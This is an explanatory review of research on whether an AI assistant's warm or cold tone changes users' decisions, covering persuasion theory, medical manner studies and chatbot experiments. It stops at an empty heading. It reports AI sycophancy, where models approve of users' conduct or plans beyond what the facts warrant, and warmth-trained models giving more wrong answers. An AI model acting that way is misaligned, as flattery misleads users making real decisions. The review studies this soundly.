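# Does the Tone of an AI Assistant Change What People Decide? Evidence from Persuasion and Framing Research

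## What tone is, and what it means for tone to change a decision

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a computer program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The tone of its replies is their manner, which may be friendly, neutral, cold or blunt. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have begun to ask whether people who get advice in a warm reply decide differently from people who get the same advice in a cold one.

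People bring real decisions to AI assistants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied a sample of about 639,000 conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Roughly 6% were requests for personal guidance, and 26% of those concerned work and careers.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose a user has a salaried job and an idea for an app that helps restaurants waste less food. She has eight months of savings, and two restaurants have agreed to try the app for free. She asks an assistant whether to leave her job and build it. Here are four replies she might get.

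| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| **Go ahead** | "Hi there! Thank you for telling me about this, I can see how much it matters to you. My advice is to leave the job. Eight months of savings gives you time to build, and two restaurants are already willing to try the app. Take care, and come back any time!" | "Leave the job. Eight months of savings gives you time to build, and two restaurants are already willing to try the app." |
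| **Do not** | "Hi there! Thank you for telling me about this, I can see how much it matters to you. My advice is to keep the job. Eight months of savings runs out quickly, and neither restaurant has offered to pay. Take care, and come back any time!" | "Keep the job. Eight months of savings runs out quickly, and neither restaurant has offered to pay." |

The substance of a reply is its claims, advice and reasons. Replies in the same row of the table have the same substance and differ only in tone. Substance changes from row to row, so only a comparison within a row isolates tone.

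Here is an invented example of what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose 100 people read each reply. Of those told to go ahead, 55% resign after the warm version and 50% after the cold one, a difference of five percentage points. Of those told not to, 15% resign after the warm version and 20% after the cold one. Somebody who compares the warm "go ahead" with the cold "do not" finds a gap of 35 points and may well attribute it to the warmth, although 30 of those points come from the advice. Averaging the effect of warmth across both kinds of advice would hide it. In this example, warmth makes people more likely to follow whichever advice they got, so it raises resignations by five points in one case and lowers them by five in the other, and the average effect is zero.

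Warmth here means signs of friendliness and care, such as greetings, praise, empathy and emojis. Coldness means a marked lack of these signs, or signs of the opposite. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) instead defines warmth as the degree to which a model's outputs lead users to infer good intentions. Its "cold" style is direct, concise and emotionally neutral, which other researchers would call neutral. Very few studies in this literature test a rude assistant. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) deliberately left out a hostile condition, partly because developers design commercial assistants to avoid hostility.

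Sycophancy differs from warmth, though the two often occur together. It means agreeing with users, or approving of them, more than the facts or an impartial judge would warrant. One of Anthropic's examples, telling a user that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", closely matches the app builder's case. The fault is in the substance of the reply, so if eight months of savings is plainly too little, both "go ahead" replies in the table are sycophantic, including the curt one, and the warm "do not" reply is not.

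Sun and Wang make the same distinction, using "stance" for what the model says and "demeanor" for how it says it. They varied the two separately in an experiment with 224 people who discussed driverless cars with a chatbot. In practice, the two are hard to separate. Their complimentary demeanor included describing the user's worry as thoughtful and responsible, which is also a judgment about the user's reasoning. The warm replies in the table avoid this problem by thanking the user without praising the plan. Opening with "What a brilliant idea!" and then advising her to keep the job would have given her two conflicting judgments of her plan.

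### What counts as a changed decision

A reply can change how the user feels about the assistant, what she believes, what she says she will do, and what she does. It can change some of these without changing the others. She may like the warm assistant better but think no differently about the app, or grow more confident in the app but still be in the same job a year later.

Researchers use separate words for some of these. Persuasion is a change in a person's opinion or confidence after a message. Reliance is following the assistant's answer or advice in a decision, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured both persuasion and reliance in one experiment. Its 407 participants read about a fictional city that plans a flood barrier and about experts who recommend setting money aside for its risks. An assistant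 then gave them arguments that the experts had exaggerated. The study measured persuasion by the shift in a participant's confidence in the experts, on a scale from 0 to 100, and reliance by whether the participant still approved the budget. The reliance measure is a stated decision about an imaginary city, so it is closer to "what she says she will do" than to a resignation letter.

Measuring overreliance requires a question with a known answer, which the app builder's question lacks. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, therefore asked 199 people factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. (The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins; the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.) The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers counted how often participants accepted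 its answers.

### Why chat logs cannot answer the question

The companies that run assistants hold millions of real conversations, but these logs don't show what users decided after the conversation ended. A researcher could find users who asked about leaving a job and sort the replies they received into warm and cold, but couldn't see who quit. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts in its own study do not show how people acted on the guidance or what they would have done without it.

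Follow-up interviews could show what people did, but they would not fix the comparison, because users do not receive replies at random. People choose their assistant, many choose its settings, and the mood of their messages affects the tone of the replies. For example, a user who has almost decided to resign writes an excited message, gets an excited reply and resigns. The data would show an excited reply followed by a resignation, but both may come from the excitement she already felt.

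There is good evidence that models mirror their users, at least in their choice of words. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. It measured how much more likely than usual each side was to use a type of word right after the other side had used it. For function words, such as pronouns and conjunctions, the average increase in English was 6.8 percentage points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for its users. For common nouns, it was 44 points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. The conversations came from the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The study did not score them for warmth, so it shows mirroring of vocabulary but only suggests mirroring of mood.

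The substance of the assistant's replies also shifts with the user. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 18% of the guidance conversations in which people pushed back against Claude and in 9% of those in which they did not. The user's state of mind, the assistant's tone and the assistant's advice are therefore mixed together in conversation logs, and we have to separate them to tell whether tone changes decisions.

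### What random assignment does

With random assignment, the tone a user gets doesn't depend on who the user is. A computer picks the warm or the cold version at random for each participant, so excited and cautious people are split about evenly between the two groups. The same is true of people with any other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. In the flood-barrier experiment, the four groups of 100 to 103 people began with average confidence in the experts of 66.5, 67.3, 66.6 and 68.7. Because the groups were so similar at the start, a clear gap between them at the end is unlikely to come from differences in who was in them.

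Random assignment alone can't show which part of a reply caused an effect, so the replies being compared should differ only in tone. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) randomly gave people a friendly or a direct chatbot to help them find an embassy on a map. Both chatbots followed the same route, but the friendly one also made remarks about local landmarks and repeated instructions when the user seemed confused. If the friendly group finds the embassy more often, the reason may be the extra help from repeated instructions rather than the friendly tone.

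Other designs come closer to the table of four replies. For the factual questions, Yazan and colleagues had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral chatbot's answers to keep the facts the same. In the flood-barrier experiment, every assistant drew on the same counterarguments, and the warm version added greetings, praise for the question and emojis. The closest published match is an experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026). The 804 participants imagined themselves in a personal dispute in which online readers had judged them to be in the wrong. Each read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct, in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one. This is the same two-by-two layout as the table, but about a personal dispute instead of an app. The experiment had no neutral verdict,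 and adding one would not be simple because the researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval.

An experimenter also has to check that participants noticed the intended difference. For tone, this manipulation check usually means asking people how warm the assistant seemed. On a seven-point scale, the warm assistants scored 5.41 and the neutral ones 4.49 in the flood-barrier experiment, and 5.66 and 4.78 in the factual-question experiment. The manipulation worked both times, but even the "neutral" assistants scored above the scale's midpoint of 4. Both experiments therefore compared a somewhat warm assistant with a warmer one, and they provide little evidence about the effect of a cold reply.

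### Reading the numbers

Papers in this field report their results in several units, and the same effect can look large in one and tiny in another.

A *standardised coefficient* (often written β) expresses an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. In the flood-barrier experiment, the coefficient for warmth on persuasion was −0.150 for assistants that did not tailor their explanations to the user's background. The minus sign means that the warm assistant persuaded people less. Because half the participants had a warm assistant, the step from neutral to warm equals two standard deviations of warmth, so the full effect is 0.30 standard deviations of the outcome. One standard deviation of the outcome was about 24 points of confidence, so the effect was roughly seven points on the 100-point scale. Not every β is standardised. In Cheng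 and colleagues' paper, β = 2.07 for the effect of approval on how right people felt means 2.07 steps on a seven-point scale, which is a much larger effect.

An *odds ratio* compares two chances by dividing the odds of one by the odds of the other. A 50% chance has odds of 1 to 1 and a 60% chance has odds of 1.5 to 1, so the odds ratio between them is 1.5. Many papers instead report the natural logarithm of that ratio as a coefficient. Ibrahim and colleagues trained five language models to write more warmly and then counted their mistakes. Wrong answers became 7.43 percentage points more likely, with a coefficient of 0.4266, which is an odds ratio of about 1.5. In the factual-question experiment, the coefficient for agreeing with a warm chatbot's wrong answers was 0.72, an odds ratio of about 2. Doubling the odds less than doubles the chance, raising a 50% chance to 67% and a 10% chance to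 18%.

A *confidence interval* gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the usual 95% interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. In the earlier example, 55 of the 100 people who read the warm "go ahead" reply resigned, compared with 50 of the 100 who read the other version. The best estimate is that warmth adds five percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about nine points fewer resignations to about 19 points more.

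That interval includes zero, so a paper would call the result "not significant". This means that a gap of this size could easily occur by chance if tone had no effect, not that tone has been shown to have no effect. An effect of 15 points would matter a great deal in practice, and it is as compatible with those figures as an effect of minus five.

The flood-barrier experiment is an example of this. Among people who had first approved the budget and whose assistant did not tailor its explanations, 41 of 68 (60%) rejected it after talking to the neutral assistant, compared with 42 of 73 (58%) after talking to the warm one. A simple calculation from those counts gives an interval for the difference in rejection rates from about 19 points lower with warmth to about 13 points higher. The researchers' model, which allows for differences between participants, puts the standardised effect at −0.042,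 with an interval from −0.201 to 0.117. Yazan and colleagues correctly write that warmth did not "detectably" change decisions. Narrowing the range would take more participants.

### Three possible answers

Tone might change people's decisions by itself, as one might expect from framing effects, in which different words for the same options change what people choose. People might instead decide mainly on the substance of what the assistant says, with tone adding little. Tone could also affect decisions indirectly, because a warmer or colder assistant gives different advice or keeps different people listening.

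The difference along a row of the table is the *direct* effect of tone, with the substance held fixed. Tone can also affect decisions *indirectly*, by changing the advice or how much people use the assistant. An experiment that fixes the advice and makes everyone read to the end will miss these indirect effects, however many people take part.

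## The case that tone by itself moves people

If tone has a direct effect, the warm "go ahead" should make the app builder somewhat more likely to resign than the cold one. This can happen even if she is sensible and considers the reasons, as long as she can't fully check the advice and a friendly manner changes how much weight she gives it. Psychologists had explanations for such an effect long before chatbots existed.

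### Why a friendly manner might count

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the *elaboration likelihood model* of persuasion in the 1980s. By "elaboration" they meant thinking through the arguments in a message. This takes effort, so people do it only if they care about the question and can judge the arguments. They are then persuaded by strong arguments but not by weak ones. People who lack the motive or the ability often form an opinion anyway, from quick cues such as whether the speaker is likeable or well qualified. Petty and Cacioppo called persuasion by argument the central route and persuasion by cues the peripheral route. Most real cases fall between the two.

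In 1981 Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman tested how having a personal stake in an issue affects persuasion. Students heard a proposal for an extra examination before graduation. Some believed it would start the next year, and others believed it would start in ten years, after they had left. Those who might have to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to whether the proposal was attributed to a national commission on higher education or to a high-school class.

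Greetings and emojis are cues of this quick kind, but they might still sway the app builder, even though she has every reason to think hard about her job. She probably can't tell whether eight months of savings is enough to launch a product that no restaurant has paid for. Shelly Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran found in 1994 that a trusted source could sway even people who were thinking hard if the arguments were ambiguous, because the source affected how they interpreted those arguments. If friendliness works the same way, it should matter most when the reasons are hard to weigh, as they are for a lot of the advice people want from an assistant.

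Susan Fiske and her colleagues offered a reason why friendliness should count in an adviser's favour in their 2002 work on social judgement. When people meet someone new, they use signs of warmth to judge whether that person means them well, and signs of competence to judge whether the person can act on those intentions. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) reviews the research on these two judgements. In one study it cites, ratings of 200 personality traits for warmth and competence accounted for 97% of the variation in how favourable the traits seemed. In others, adults and children formed both impressions after seeing a face for a tenth of a second.

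Warmth can make advice more persuasive in two ways. A listener who believes the adviser means well has one less reason to discount the advice. People also tend to rate a warm person as more competent, so they may assume a friendly adviser has knowledge it hasn't shown.

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply their social habits to computers even though they know they are dealing with machines. In one of Nass's experiments, people rated a computer's performance more generously when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. People may therefore respond to a chatbot's greetings even though there is no goodwill behind them.

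The closest of these experiments to the present question is B. J. Fogg and Nass's, published in 1997. Their 41 participants played an animal-guessing game with a computer and suggested questions to improve it. One group received praise they believed was based on their suggestions. A second received praise after learning that it had nothing to do with the quality of their work, and a third got plain feedback. The second group reported a better mood than the third, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more. They responded much like the people who took the praise as sincere.

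Praise usually gives people some information about their work. Here the flattered group knew that it gave them none, but they still warmed to the computer, which neatly demonstrates the effect of manner. However, each group had only about 14 people, and none of these outcomes is a decision made on the computer's advice.

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed another route, *mood as information*. People often judge a thing by how they feel when they think about it, and they can mistake a feeling from elsewhere for a reaction to the thing itself. In their 1983 study, people who answered the telephone on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives than people who answered on rainy days. The gap closed when the interviewer began by asking about the weather, presumably because people then knew where their mood had come from. A cheerful reply might likewise lift the app builder's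 mood, and she might take her good mood as a sign that the plan is good.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than its fame suggests. In 2013, Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless looked for the weather effect in survey answers from more than a million Americans and found no reliable sign of it.

Mood and trust also lead to different predictions. If warmth works through trust, it should strengthen whatever advice the assistant gives, so the warm "do not" should keep more people in their jobs than the cold one. If it works through mood, the warm "do not" should make the app builder feel better about her plan, which would work against the advice. An experiment that tests only encouraging replies can't distinguish these two explanations.

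### What a practitioner's warmth does to patients

Patients, like users of an assistant, mostly can't check the advice they get, and medical researchers have tested the effect of a practitioner's manner by assigning it at random. In *Components of placebo effect* (2008), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues studied 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome. Some stayed on a waiting list. The rest received sham acupuncture, with a device that only appears to pierce the skin, from a practitioner who was either businesslike or warm, attentive and confident. After three weeks, 28% of the waiting-list group reported adequate relief, compared with 44% of those with the businesslike practitioner and 62% of those with the warm one. The warmer manner added 18 percentage points, slightly more than the 16 from the sham treatment.

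The businesslike practitioners told patients that they could not converse with them, so this experiment comes closer to testing coldness than most chatbot experiments do. But the warm practitioners did more than act friendly. According to Howe and colleagues, they asked extra questions about the symptoms, mentioned their long experience with the treatment and paused for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence. These behaviors suggest competence, and some also add substance to the consultation.

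In a 2017 experiment with 164 healthy volunteers, Lauren Howe, Parker Goyer and Alia Crum varied a practitioner's message and manner separately. A research assistant playing the practitioner pricked each volunteer's skin with histamine, which raises an itchy bump, and then rubbed in an ordinary moisturiser. She told some volunteers that the cream would reduce the reaction and others that it would make the reaction worse. Her manner was warm or cold, and competent or clumsy. To seem warm, she introduced herself, used the volunteer's name, made eye contact and sat closer. To seem clumsy, she used filler words and put the blood-pressure cuff on upside down. Every version took the same amount of time.

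When the practitioner was both warm and competent, the bumps shrank more among volunteers who expected relief than among those who expected the opposite. When she was neither, her words made no difference. This fits the trust explanation, because a better manner strengthened the effect of her statement, whichever one she had made. Warmth alone had a limited effect, since the warm but clumsy practitioner and the cold but competent one had equally middling effects. The bumps were also a bodily response, and nobody in the study had to make a decision.

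Adherence is closer to a decision, because the patient chooses whether to take the pills. Kelly Zolnierek and Robin DiMatteo pooled 106 correlational studies and 21 experiments in *Physician communication and patient adherence to treatment* (2009). Patients whose doctors communicated poorly had a 19% higher risk of not following their treatment. In the experiments, training doctors in communication multiplied the odds of adherence by 1.62. If half of patients would otherwise follow their treatment, which is roughly usual for long-term conditions, the training raises that share to 62%. This would be a large effect if it came directly from tone.

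Other pooled results are weaker. *The effect of physician-patient collaboration on patient adherence in non-psychiatric medicine* (2009) combined 48 studies and found an average effect of 0.145 standard deviations. Keshtkar, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between healthcare practitioners’ communication and patient adherence to treatment*, reviewed studies published since 2014. All 18 observational studies linked better communication with better adherence, but such studies can't rule out that doctors are nicer to patients who cooperate. The six randomised trials, with 733 patients in total, gave a pooled effect of 0.42 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.93. Keshtkar and colleagues rated the certainty of the trial evidence as very low.

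Those trials may disagree partly because they measured adherence differently. Patients who report their own adherence may overstate it to please a nurse they like. In a Turkish trial with 80 cancer patients, who reported their own adherence, the group that got the extra communication scored 83.0 and the control group 68.1. In the largest trial, researchers checked the pharmacy records of 377 French diabetes patients, and the corresponding averages were 94.8 and 92.3.

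The bigger problem is that none of the six trials tested warmth alone. Nurses, pharmacists and doctors counselled patients, telephoned them or interviewed them about their motives, all of which also involves giving them information. The medical evidence makes it quite believable that manner matters, since the one experiment that isolated it found an effect. But we can't tell from it how many of Zolnierek and DiMatteo's 12 points came from friendliness and how many from clearer instructions.

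### Chatty and extroverted assistants

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) studied whether a conversational style makes people believe false health information. They told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list, got a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style, and rated its credibility. One of the false claims was that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry's (2026) report for Penn State University.

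Participants found the more conversational assistant more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and can't detect emotions. The conversational style made people less likely to apply it. This result is close to what Reeves and Nass would have predicted. Liao and Sundar registered their design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

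Some participants also had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer. Credibility fell among those who pressed it, but a small warning icon alone was not enough to lower credibility. This seems to fit the elaboration likelihood model, in which a cue has less influence once people examine the claim. However, some of the participants could choose whether to press the button, and those who did may already have been suspicious.

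The study is limited in two ways as evidence about warmth. First, "conversational" covers more than friendliness. Sundar's explanation, in McVerry's article, is that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question, and a cold reply can be tailored too. Second, the study measured what people believed about the assistant, and someone may rate it as more credible but still never consider replacing chemotherapy with ginger.

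*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested tone's effect on a choice. Each of the 31 participants played an investor with a written profile, discussed four stocks with an AI adviser, and ranked the stocks by how much they wanted to invest in them. They did this once with an "extroverted" adviser and once with a "conscientious" one. A financial expert had already ranked the stocks for each profile. The correlation between participants' rankings and the expert's was 0.26 with the conscientious adviser and 0.122 with the extroverted one, where 1 is perfect agreement and random ranking would average zero. Yet participants were more willing to use the extroverted adviser, by 5.46 to 4.89 on a seven-point scale (p = .005, meaning a gap at least this large would occur about once in 200 tries if the two were equal).

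This study is weaker evidence than other researchers, including Yazan and colleagues, suggest when they cite it as a case of people trusting a warm adviser that guides them worse. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the difference between 0.26 and 0.122. With only four stocks to rank, two groups of 30 people ranking at random would typically differ by about 0.15, so the gap could easily be noise. The extroverted adviser scored reliably higher on emotional trust only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded well enough (5.24 against 4.71, p = .034), not among all participants (5.15 against 5.04, p = .600). The researchers compared seven ratings in two sets of participants, and three of those 14 comparisons reached significance.

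The two advisers also differed in more than warmth. The instructions made the extroverted one agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and gave the conscientious one the opposite traits. Several participants found the conscientious adviser less confident. Most importantly, the extroverted adviser emphasized a stock's attractions and skipped over serious drawbacks. If people did choose worse with it, the missing information is the most likely reason. That would be an indirect effect of tone, because the personality changed the advice.

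*Rethinking conversation styles of chatbots from the customer perspective* reports an experiment that varied warmth and competence separately. Its 320 participants responded to a shopping chatbot that was warm or cold and competent or incompetent. Warmth made shopping feel less risky and the relationship with the chatbot feel closer, but only competence made people more willing to accept the chatbot. This counts against the idea that people think a friendly assistant is more capable, at least when they can see its ability for themselves.

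### The same facts in a warmer voice

The best chatbot evidence for a direct effect comes from the 199 people who answered factual questions in Yazan and colleagues' experiment. The warm chatbot rewrote the neutral answers, and the researchers made every warm answer open with "Amazing question!" and close with a cheerful offer to explore the topic further. Participants answered six questions with four options each. They saw the chatbot's answer automatically and could then message the chatbot, search the web or visit any other site. About 60% never messaged it, so most participants got only the prepared answers from the chatbot.

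When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer (95% CI for the odds ratio about 1.1 to 3.9, p = .030).

The size of this effect in percentage points depends on the baseline. In the researchers' model, a participant with average trust, confidence and other measured traits, facing an average question, has log-odds of −0.60, or a 35% chance, of agreeing with a wrong answer given in a neutral tone. Adding the warmth coefficient of 0.72 raises the log-odds to 0.12, or a 53% chance. Warmth therefore adds about 18 percentage points for this typical participant, though the interval runs from 2 to 33 points.

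Across the whole group, the average change is smaller than it is for a typical person, because many people are far from typical. Doubling the odds raises someone who accepts 95% of wrong answers only to about 97%, and someone who accepts 5% only to about 10%. Habits did vary widely in the experiment, where 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one. A rough calculation that averages over the model's estimated differences between people and between questions gives a rise from about 40% to 52%. Also allowing for differences in trust and the other measured traits reduces the effect to around ten points, which would still be serious for a change as small as an exclamation mark and some emojis.

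Agreement with wrong answers rose, but accuracy did not fall detectably. With four options, a person who rejects the chatbot's wrong answer may well pick another wrong one, so some of the people persuaded by warmth would have been wrong anyway. Accuracy across all six questions also did not change detectably (coefficient 0.18, p = .225).

Yazan and colleagues' main models tested for an effect of warmth in eight ways, and only one result was significant. The tests covered agreement and accuracy for right answers, wrong answers and both together, plus three ways of checking an answer. Agreement and accuracy are the same thing for right answers, so they count as one test. If warmth had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three. The tests overlap, so the true chance is lower, but not low enough to ignore. The researchers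 had also predicted that warmth would increase agreement in general, but that result was not significant (0.47, p = .077).

The same tables contain the best defence of the claim that tone moves people. The coefficient for agreement was 0.66 (p = .057) for right answers, almost the same as the 0.72 (p = .030) for wrong ones. Yazan and colleagues stress the wrong answers because only that result was statistically significant, but the two p-values are hardly different. The pattern looks like a general push towards agreement that 199 people were too few to measure well. The theories also imply a general push, because "Amazing question!" is just as friendly above a false answer as above a true one. Since half the chatbot's answers were right, such a push would help people about as often as it hurt them, leaving accuracy much the same.

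The statistical models also adjust for participants' trust in chatbots and for how hard each question seemed for the chatbot, both of which participants reported after seeing its answers. If warmth works by raising trust, adjusting for trust removes part of the effect being measured. It can also distort the comparison in the other direction, because users of the warm and neutral chatbots who report equal trust may differ in other ways. Comparing the two groups' agreement rates without these adjustments would avoid both problems.

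Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when asked how they had decided what to believe. Three counted it in the chatbot's favour and four held it against it, including one who complained that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". The other 192 didn't mention warmth, which Yazan and colleagues take as a sign that it works without people noticing. That is possible, and Fogg and Nass's flattered players show that people can respond to a computer's praise without believing in it. But people would also have no reason to mention warmth if it had no effect on them.

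Small samples don't rule out an effect of tone either, and a truly cold chatbot might have produced a larger difference than the neutral one did. Above all, a single result at p = .030 should be replicated. The closest to a replication is the same three researchers' flood-barrier experiment, which had twice as many people and found that the warm assistant persuaded them less.

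## The case that substance decides and tone adds little

The opposite view is that the app builder responds to what the assistant tells her about her savings and the two restaurants, and that its greeting has little effect. On this view, even if people like a friendly assistant and trust it more, that doesn't make them much more likely to follow its advice.

Under the elaboration likelihood model, people with a stake in a question respond mainly to the arguments, so tone may have little effect on them. An assistant can also produce a page of relevant facts in seconds, and a cheerful opening may add little to their influence.

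### The same verdict from a friend and from a machine

Cheng and colleagues ran the experiment most like the table of four replies, giving 804 people an approving or disapproving reply in a warm or neutral style. In one of its four imaginary disputes, the narrator's wife is pregnant, and the narrator shares the news at a family Christmas three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had replied that the narrator was not in the wrong. The researchers had it write the opposite reply from Reddit readers' criticisms. They then had it rewrite both replies in the tone of a close friend, opening with "Hey there", while keeping the content the same.

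Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right their behaviour had been and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table gives the effects in scale points, with 95% intervals. The last row is the sum of two published coefficients, so its intervals are approximate.

| | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Approving instead of disapproving (neutral style) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
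| Warm instead of neutral (disapproving reply) | +0.15 (−0.16 to 0.47) | +0.12 (−0.18 to 0.43) |
| Warm instead of neutral (approving reply) | +0.08 (−0.2 to 0.4) | −0.09 (−0.4 to 0.2) |

The verdict moved people by one to two points, and the style by about a tenth of a point. None of the style effects was significant, and the effect of warmth did not differ significantly between the two verdicts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing an assistant's style is unlikely to protect users from its flattery.

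The experiment rules out a large effect of style, but not one that would matter to somebody in the app builder's position. Averaged over both verdicts, warmth made people feel 0.12 points more in the right, with an interval from about −0.1 to 0.34. An effect at the top of that range would be a sixth of the verdict's effect, and about a fifth of the standard deviation of participants' ratings (about 1.6 points). If a warm reply shifted the app builder's inclination to resign by a fifth of a standard deviation, her chance of resigning would rise from, say, 50% to roughly 58%.

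The comparison also favours substance, because approval and disapproval are opposite verdicts, while a warm reply and a neutral one differ only moderately in manner. The ratio between 2.07 and 0.12 depends on the replies the researchers wrote. Comparing an approving reply with a lukewarm one would have produced a smaller effect of substance, and comparing a friendly reply with an insulting one might have produced a larger effect of tone.

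However, at least one of the "neutral" replies was colder than most in this literature. It called the announcement "poorly thought out" and suggested that such insensitivity might be why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The warm version left out that suggestion and said the news "might have felt a bit insensitive". Its criticism was therefore milder as well as friendlier, which should have made an effect easier to find.

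Crossing style with verdict also helps to distinguish trust from mood as explanations for any effect of style. Trust should strengthen the effect of either verdict, while mood should make people feel more in the right regardless of the verdict. The effects on ratings of rightness lean towards mood and those on willingness to make amends lean towards trust, but all are too close to zero to give either explanation any real support.

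Style did affect what people thought of the assistant. In Cheng and colleagues' regressions, warmth raised moral trust, which covers qualities such as honesty and goodwill, by about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the assistant disapproved, and lowered it by about 0.2 points when the assistant approved. Participants evidently noticed the style, but it didn't detectably change how they judged themselves.

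### More trust, the same influence

A second experiment gives further reason to doubt that tone affects decisions through trust. Cheng and colleagues showed 801 people the neutral-style replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Those who thought the author was human rated the author 1.09 points higher for moral trust and 0.56 points higher for trust in their abilities. But the supposed author made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and didn't significantly change the effect of the verdict. Approval still made people feel 1.55 points more in the right and 1.04 points less willing to make amends.

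In one contrary result, the verdict had a stronger effect on participants who saw the adviser as objective. But the researchers didn't assign that impression at random, and people may well call an adviser objective because they have already accepted its view.

In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. Both versions of the assistant had instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, but only one had instructions to treat the user's conduct as justified. People who talked to that version felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. These effects are at most half the size of those in the first experiment, perhaps because people know more about their own disputes than any assistant does. Substance therefore still matters when the dispute is real and the tone is similar, but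 this experiment can't show how little tone matters because it didn't vary tone.

### A warm assistant that persuaded people less

Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment varied the arguments less. Each answer had one sentence that responded to the question, three bullet points and a closing sentence that encouraged the participant to reconsider the experts' budget. Half the assistants also tailored their explanations with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies. The table shows the average fall in participants' confidence in the experts, on the 0-to-100 scale. A larger fall means the assistant was more persuasive.

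| | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| **Not tailored** | 11.5 | 4.0 |
| **Tailored** | 4.4 | 8.2 |

Warmth alone and tailoring alone each removed about two thirds of the plain assistant's effect. Combining them restored most of the lost effect, and the warm, tailored assistant didn't differ significantly from the plain one.

Yazan and colleagues suggest several reasons for this, none of which they tested. The plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, and earlier research found that such a source is more persuasive than a warm but incompetent one when people want to be accurate. Participants may have taken the praise as a sign that the assistant was trying to win them over. Emojis can make a writer seem less competent in formal settings. As for the combination, references to somebody's hobbies may seem natural from a friendly assistant but odd from a neutral one.

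The trust ratings give weak support to the first explanation. On a seven-point scale, participants' average trust in the assistant's honesty and lack of bias was 5.09 for the plain version and 4.87 for the warm one, but the four groups did not differ significantly. Their comfort in relying on it was almost the same for both versions, at 4.60 and 4.56. Warmth therefore did not produce the extra trust that was supposed to make it persuasive.

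Answer length complicates the comparison mainly for tailoring. Tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the budget, so they may have diluted the arguments. Warm answers were no longer than neutral ones even though they included a greeting, so the rest of their text must have been slightly shorter. They were also easier to read, scoring 33.9 on a standard readability scale against 26.4 for the plain answers. When the researchers adjusted for readability, the standardised effect of warmth shrank from −0.150 to −0.096 and was no longer significant. This doesn't show that readability was responsible, because the instruction to be warm changed both warmth and readability, and it isn't obvious why clearer text should persuade people less.

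There are also statistical reasons to doubt the seven-point loss. Averaged over tailored and untailored assistants, warmth reduced persuasion by only 1.9 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.5 to a gain of 2.8. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a loss of about 9.5 points, and a lower chance of detecting a loss of seven. A significant estimate from a study this size is likely to be too large, because a smaller one would not have reached significance. The researchers also had not predicted that the two cues would each reduce persuasion alone but cancel out when combined.

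If the loss is real, it is evidence that tone matters, but in the opposite direction from the factual-question experiment, where warmth seemed to make people accept more wrong answers. Both results could be right if, for example, a friendly manner makes a short answer people can't check more persuasive but weakens a series of arguments they are trying to assess. Both could also be due to chance, with the true effect close to zero. With one result of about p = .03 on each side, we can't tell.

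The decisions support the substance view more clearly. Before the conversation, 291 of the 407 participants approved the budget, and afterwards only 136 did. In each of the four groups, between 54% and 60% of those who had approved it changed their minds, so the result was nearly the same whatever the tone, though the margin of error already described is wide. No group decided twice without an assistant, so some people might have changed their minds anyway. But only 11 of the 116 people who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, which suggests that the arguments probably account for most of the change.

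### Facts against rapport

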